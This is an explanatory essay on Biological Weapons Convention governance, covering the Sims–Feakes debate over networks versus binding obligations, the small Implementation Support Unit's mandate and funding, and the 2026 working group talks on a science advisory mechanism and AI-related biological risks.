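They also say little about how to tell whether the web was working. They consider it "largely immaterial" whether people call it a web, a regime or a network, as long as its parts are in place. But a government can have many codes, committees and export rules without knowing whether they would stop anyone.

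### Networks or binding obligations?

McLeish and Feakes (2008), in *Biosecurity and stakeholders*, went further and called biological weapons a "post-disarmament" issue. They thought the problem now needed "management" or "governance" more than disarmament or arms control. They thought treaties and governments still mattered, but so did networks and non-state groups, whose increased role they set out to explain.

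There was some evidence of such a change at the BWC. As Feakes and colleagues had reported the year before, 23 scientific and professional bodies took part in a BWC expert meeting in 2005 as guests. A record 33 non-governmental organisations attended the Review Conference in 2006. The EU also entrusted one of its outreach programmes on the treaty to a civil society group, the BWPP. More outsiders were attending, but these figures don't show that they changed any decisions, and the states parties still made all of them.

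"Post-disarmament" also sounds too optimistic. In his terrorism chapter, Feakes himself recalled that the Soviet Union began a huge secret weapons programme at almost the same time as it signed the BWC, and that Iraq started one in the 1970s. He wrote that the danger from state programmes had "not totally gone away". A code of conduct for scientists would be very unlikely to have stopped the Soviet government from pursuing its programme.

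Nicholas Sims, of the London School of Economics, made the case for the BWC in the next chapter of Bellany's book. He saw it as above all a disarmament treaty, in which all states have the same obligations to one another. He called its relationship to preventing bioterrorism "indirect, tangential and incidental". He warned that governments would let themselves "off the hook" if they treated it mainly as a way to stop terrorists, because the ban also applies to their own armies and laboratories. He wanted annual meetings, scientific and legal advisory panels and a standing secretariat, and eventually a permanent organisation like the OPCW.

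Much of this is compatible with what Feakes wrote. Both men wanted strong national laws, and neither wanted to rebuild the BWC around terrorism. Sims thought a treaty had limits, since it cannot bind countries outside it and its members may cheat. Feakes and his co-authors called the treaties a "very significant" part of the response. Both also saw some value in the new ISU, though Sims thought it only slightly reduced the BWC's lack of institutions.

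The two approaches conflict when a government uses one to avoid the other. In 2002 the United States said that the most effective measures against biological weapons lay outside the BWC, and that it would not support any meetings of the treaty's members before 2006. It relented later that year, partly because it needed allies over Iraq. Feakes quoted the American statement but did not spell out the problem it raises for his own approach, which is that a government that dislikes binding commitments can always say it prefers more flexible arrangements.

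Informal networks also choose their own members. India, Iran, Pakistan and others have publicly criticised the Australia Group, which some countries outside it regard as a suppliers' cartel. Bellany made a similar complaint about Resolution 1540 and the other newer measures. He thought they had a few "givers" of the law, led by the United States, and many "takers". Under the BWC, all of these countries have the same obligations.

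Sims has the better argument about states, because only a binding obligation lets one government hold another to account for a weapons programme. Feakes's approach is more useful against misuse by individuals, whom the BWC can reach only through national law. Dando and Whitby, who like the idea of a web, still call the BWC "a crucial component of the Web of Prevention" and think its persistent weakness has wasted two decades.

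## What does the chief of the BWC support unit do, and what has he said about science and AI?

Feakes was still chief of the ISU in December 2025. The report of that month's BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025) lists him as secretary and is the latest UN record of him in the post. He had been chief for eleven years by then and probably still was a year later.

At that meeting the delegates could not agree on a programme of work, or even on their rules of procedure. BWC meetings decide by consensus, so one objecting country can block either. Feakes and his staff could prepare the papers, but they could not make the delegates adopt them.

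### The unit's mandate, staff and money

According to its 2009 annual report, the BWC Implementation Support Unit was to give the treaty administrative support, help countries carry it out, support the exchange of confidence-building measures, and help the chair and states parties persuade more countries to join. In 2011 states parties added a database that matches requests for assistance with offers.

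The ISU is much smaller than the OPCW, which has about 500 staff. It began with three posts, and the December 2021 report of the BWC Preparatory Committee still lists only three people in the unit: Feakes, his deputy Hermann Lampalzer and the political affairs officer Ngoc Phuong van der Blij. She had also been Feakes's deputy secretary at the 2015 BWC Meeting of Experts. The 2022 Review Conference added a fourth post.

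States parties share the cost of the unit's regular posts and of the treaty's meetings. Around 2020 the total was about $1.4 million a year, which the philosopher Toby Ord said was less than the budget of an average McDonald's restaurant. Because some countries pay late, the members set up a working capital fund in 2018 to cover the gaps. Most of the unit's work outside the meetings, such as workshops and fellowships, depends on voluntary contributions.

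Donaldson (2024), in *Sounding the alarm on AI-enhanced bioweapons*, called the unit "severely under-resourced", and the figures support that description. More money would buy more workshops and better background papers, but it would not give the unit new powers.

### What the work consists of

Much of the job is secretarial. In 2009 the unit's staff drafted letters to governments, wrote speeches for the chairman, registered delegates, researched background documents and processed working papers. Richard Guthrie's daily reports in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) describe similar work in August 2026, when the unit circulated a new version of the draft text almost every night and had paper copies ready in the morning.

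The unit does more substantial work on confidence-building measures (CBMs), yearly reports that also cover past weapons programmes. It collects these reports and makes them available to the other members. In the unit's January 2021 newsletter, Feakes wrote that it had received 85 reports in 2020, "the most CBMs ever submitted in one year!" (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2021). This was an achievement in the first year of the pandemic, but fewer than half of the members had reported. The unit can remind the others, but it has no mandate to check whether the reports it receives are true.

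Lentzos writes in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation* that the Central African Republic became the 182nd state party in 2018. By December 2026 there were 189. The unit helps by explaining to governments what joining involves, but each country has its own reasons for joining and its own parliament to persuade, so nobody can say how many of the seven newer members would have stayed out without that help.

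The unit, which is part of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), often supports national implementation by holding workshops. It held the first one in Moldova on 3 and 4 September 2025, together with the country's public health agency and with British support, according to UNODA's *National Workshop on the Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025). These workshops explain a country's rights and duties under the treaty, including the criminal laws that Feakes, as a researcher, had found missing in many countries.

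A government that needs help, for example with drafting a biosecurity law or training laboratory staff, posts a request in the assistance database, and another government or an organisation can offer to help. The unit puts them in touch, but it has no fund of its own for meeting requests that nobody answers.

### What the chief cannot do

Feakes cannot send inspectors or declare that a country has broken the treaty. He also cannot set policy, because that is up to the states parties. UN News (2025) wrongly described the working group on strengthening the convention as verifying compliance, which neither the group nor the ISU does.

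A state party that suspects another of breaching the treaty can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Russia did both in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. States parties met in Geneva that September to hear the accusation and the replies, but reached no common conclusion. In November the Security Council voted down a Russian proposal for an investigation. The support unit's job was to keep the Geneva meeting running, and it had no authority to rule on the accusation.

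The UN can investigate an alleged use of biological weapons, but through a separate procedure that belongs to the UN Secretary-General.

### The Eighth Review Conference

As Secretary-General of the Eighth Review Conference in November 2016, Feakes ran the secretariat. The conference's president, the Hungarian ambassador György Molnár, led the negotiations.

The conference agreed on little. It renewed the ISU for another five years and decided that states parties would keep meeting annually, but it could not agree on what they should do at those meetings. It adopted none of the proposals from several governments for a regular review of science and technology, and left the work programme to be discussed at the next annual meeting, in December 2017.

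That meeting did settle it, and from 2018 there were five expert meetings a year, on cooperation, science and technology, national implementation, responses to an attack, and institutional strengthening. Feakes was also secretary of the BWC Meeting of Experts (2019) on institutional strengthening, which lasted one day, 8 August. The science meeting lasted two days. Experts could talk to one another but not take decisions, and the programme ended without creating any new institution for the treaty.

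The poor result of 2016 and the recovery a year later both depended on whether every government present could accept the text, so it would be wrong to blame the secretariat for the first or credit it with the second.

### European money

The EU has been one of the main funders of the unit's practical work. Its member states approved about €2.3 million for support to the BWC in January 2016 and about €3 million more in January 2019. UNODA carried out the projects through the ISU. The first grant paid for regional workshops before the Eighth Review Conference, help with national laws, and efforts to bring more countries into the treaty. The second continued much of this work and added networks of young scientists from developing countries. Even spread over several years, the grants were large compared with the treaty's regular budget.

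In 2002 Feakes urged the EU to pay for work of this sort, and as chief he was responsible for spending some of the money. But the public record mostly credits the unit as a whole, and Lampalzer often did the travelling. UNODA's *Regional Workshop on the Biological Weapons Convention in the Caribbean* describes a meeting where Lampalzer spoke for the ISU and the EU's ambassador to Trinidad and Tobago also spoke.

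The EU also helps pay for delegates' travel. At the working group's session in August 2026, 33 experts from developing countries attended through a sponsorship programme that the ISU runs. Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines and the United Kingdom contributed alongside the EU.

The drawback of voluntary funding is that donors choose what to pay for and can stop paying. In August 2025, the unit presented cost estimates for national and regional workshops to the working group, as CBW Events (2025) reported. A year later, it was uncertain whether a planned trust fund for international cooperation could accept EU money. The EU is not a state party, and the United States objected to wording that would let the fund take contributions from outside the membership. Every other delegation that spoke in that debate wanted a wider pool of donors. The Netherlands had warned the day before that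 it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not.

### How the treaty keeps up with science

The BWC doesn't need an amendment whenever biology changes, because Article I has its own general purpose criterion. It covers biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so a virus that someone designs with AI to cause harm is already illegal. The practical difficulty is that governments need to know what has become possible so that they can adjust their laws, laboratory rules and outbreak plans.

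At present they learn this rather haphazardly. Under the treaty, the five-yearly Review Conferences must take new science into account, and from 2018 the annual expert meetings partly covered the years between them. Since the Ninth Review Conference in 2022, science has been one of seven topics before the working group, along with verification, finance and others. No permanent group of scientists has the job of following the field and reporting on it.

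The 2022 conference decided to develop such a mechanism "with a view to establishing" it, and left the design to the working group. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats that wording. The conference made the same decision about a second mechanism, for international cooperation and assistance, which many developing countries care about more. Delegates now negotiate the two mechanisms together, and have reordered paragraphs so that the texts have the same structure.

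By August 2026 most of the science design was in place. It includes a Review Group of experts, a smaller Reporting Committee, and temporary working groups that can take up particular subjects for a set time. The experts serve as individuals, not as representatives of the governments that nominate them. The Review Group would report to states parties every year, and each Review Conference would receive a compilation covering five years. The chair modelled the group's reporting powers on those of the CWC's Scientific Advisory Board, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). Feakes previously served as secretary of one of that board's temporary working groups.

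The same body could then follow a technology from year to year and notice when an earlier assessment had gone out of date. In February 2024, scientists from all five UN regional groups met in Trieste to try this out on the benefits and risks of AI. The organisers described the exercise in the InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024). AI was a sensible subject because it is developing far too fast for a five-year cycle to follow.

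A simulation leaves out the politics, however. Delegates in Geneva have argued over what should happen if an expert hides a conflict of interest, and over how far the selection of experts must reflect geography. They also haven't settled what role consensus should play in the new bodies, which could matter more than any other part of the design. If every expert must accept a finding before the group can report it, one expert could keep an awkward conclusion from governments. Allowing the group to record disagreement would avoid this, but would make its reports somewhat less authoritative.

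The mechanism would also give the ISU more work. Under the draft, the unit would tell all states parties when a seat on the Reporting Committee fell vacant, and they would then meet informally to fill it. According to an automatic UN transcript, Iran asked on 21 August 2026 how such a meeting would work and invited either the coordinator of the talks or the ISU to explain. Pakistan, the coordinator, answered that the meeting could take place online and that the word "informally" was included to avoid extra cost.

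### The working group in December 2026

The working group opened its tenth and last session on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish a report for the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. It had already spent more than 50 days on the task.

On paper it was nearly done. Its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, marks formally agreed text in green and text agreed only in informal talks in yellow. After the August session the ISU calculated that 93.5 per cent of the draft was in one colour or the other. The figure flatters the negotiations somewhat. In August several delegations refused in the plenary to turn yellow paragraphs green, to Meyer's open annoyance, and even the green text lapses if states parties reject the report as a whole. The remaining 6.5 per cent also contained the hardest disputes:

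- Exporting countries want the last word on whether to sell biological equipment and materials, while some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal. On the last day in August, Iran, Cuba and China wanted a specific reference to Article X, on peaceful cooperation. The United States and France preferred a reference to the convention as a whole.
- Delegates had agreed almost all of the list of verification subjects for a future working group to discuss, but not whether any resulting arrangement might be legally binding.
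- The United States had not accepted donors from outside the membership.
- Meyer had set aside the questions about consensus and about the powers of the annual meeting because opinions were so far apart.

Iran and Russia had raised most of the objections in recent sessions, though the American position on donors also surprised people. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) described measurable progress on the science mechanism at the August session but questioned whether it was enough to finish on time. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie had heard individual delegates wonder whether another forum might work better, and he thought the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons,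 was an obvious choice.

In a video address to the opening of the December session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued that AI and other advances were making the destructive power of biology easier to obtain and quicker to use. "Technology is outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it," he said, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He urged delegates to agree on the report that week and to give the new mechanisms enough people and resources. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), he also said the convention lacks a permanent body to assess science, a mechanism for cooperation and a way to verify compliance.

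The working group could do much to close the first two of those gaps, but it could at most start a new discussion of the third. Meyer had suggested in August that the Tenth Review Conference should be able to put parts of the report into effect at once, since otherwise they might wait until the Eleventh, in 2032.

### What Feakes himself has said

Feakes appears to have said little in public about AI in his own name. On 3 December 2024 he spoke at a side event on biosecurity and fast-changing technology, which South Korea organised with UNODA (2024). The event's title suggests that AI may have come up, but is not evidence of his views on it.

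His unit has been more active on the subject than he has. It worked with UNIDIR on an online briefing about the most advanced AI systems on 5 February 2026, which UNIDIR announced in *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026). On 20 and 21 August, UNIDIR and the unit held two discussions alongside the working group's session, one of them on the design of the science mechanism (UNIDIR, 2026). At events like these, outside specialists can speak bluntly about risks while the ISU acts as host.

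Feakes has good reasons for his reticence. UN staff may not take instructions from any government, and they must avoid public statements that would cast doubt on their impartiality. He also works for all 189 states parties, including those that accuse one another of breaking the treaty. He can explain what the BWC prohibits, count the reports received and describe the proposals under discussion. If he argued in public that AI makes verification urgent, he would be taking a side in a negotiation that his staff were supporting. As a researcher he criticised the United States by name, which would be very hard for him to do now.

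Guterres and Meyer can speak more freely than Feakes. The Secretary-General is expected to press governments, and a chair has to push delegates towards a result. Meyer was speaking as chair when he opened the August session with remarks on AI-designed viruses and the "security challenges" they create. The ISU has drafted speeches for chairmen in the past, so some of its staff's thinking may well reach the public that way, but no sentence in a chair's speech can be reliably attributed to Feakes.
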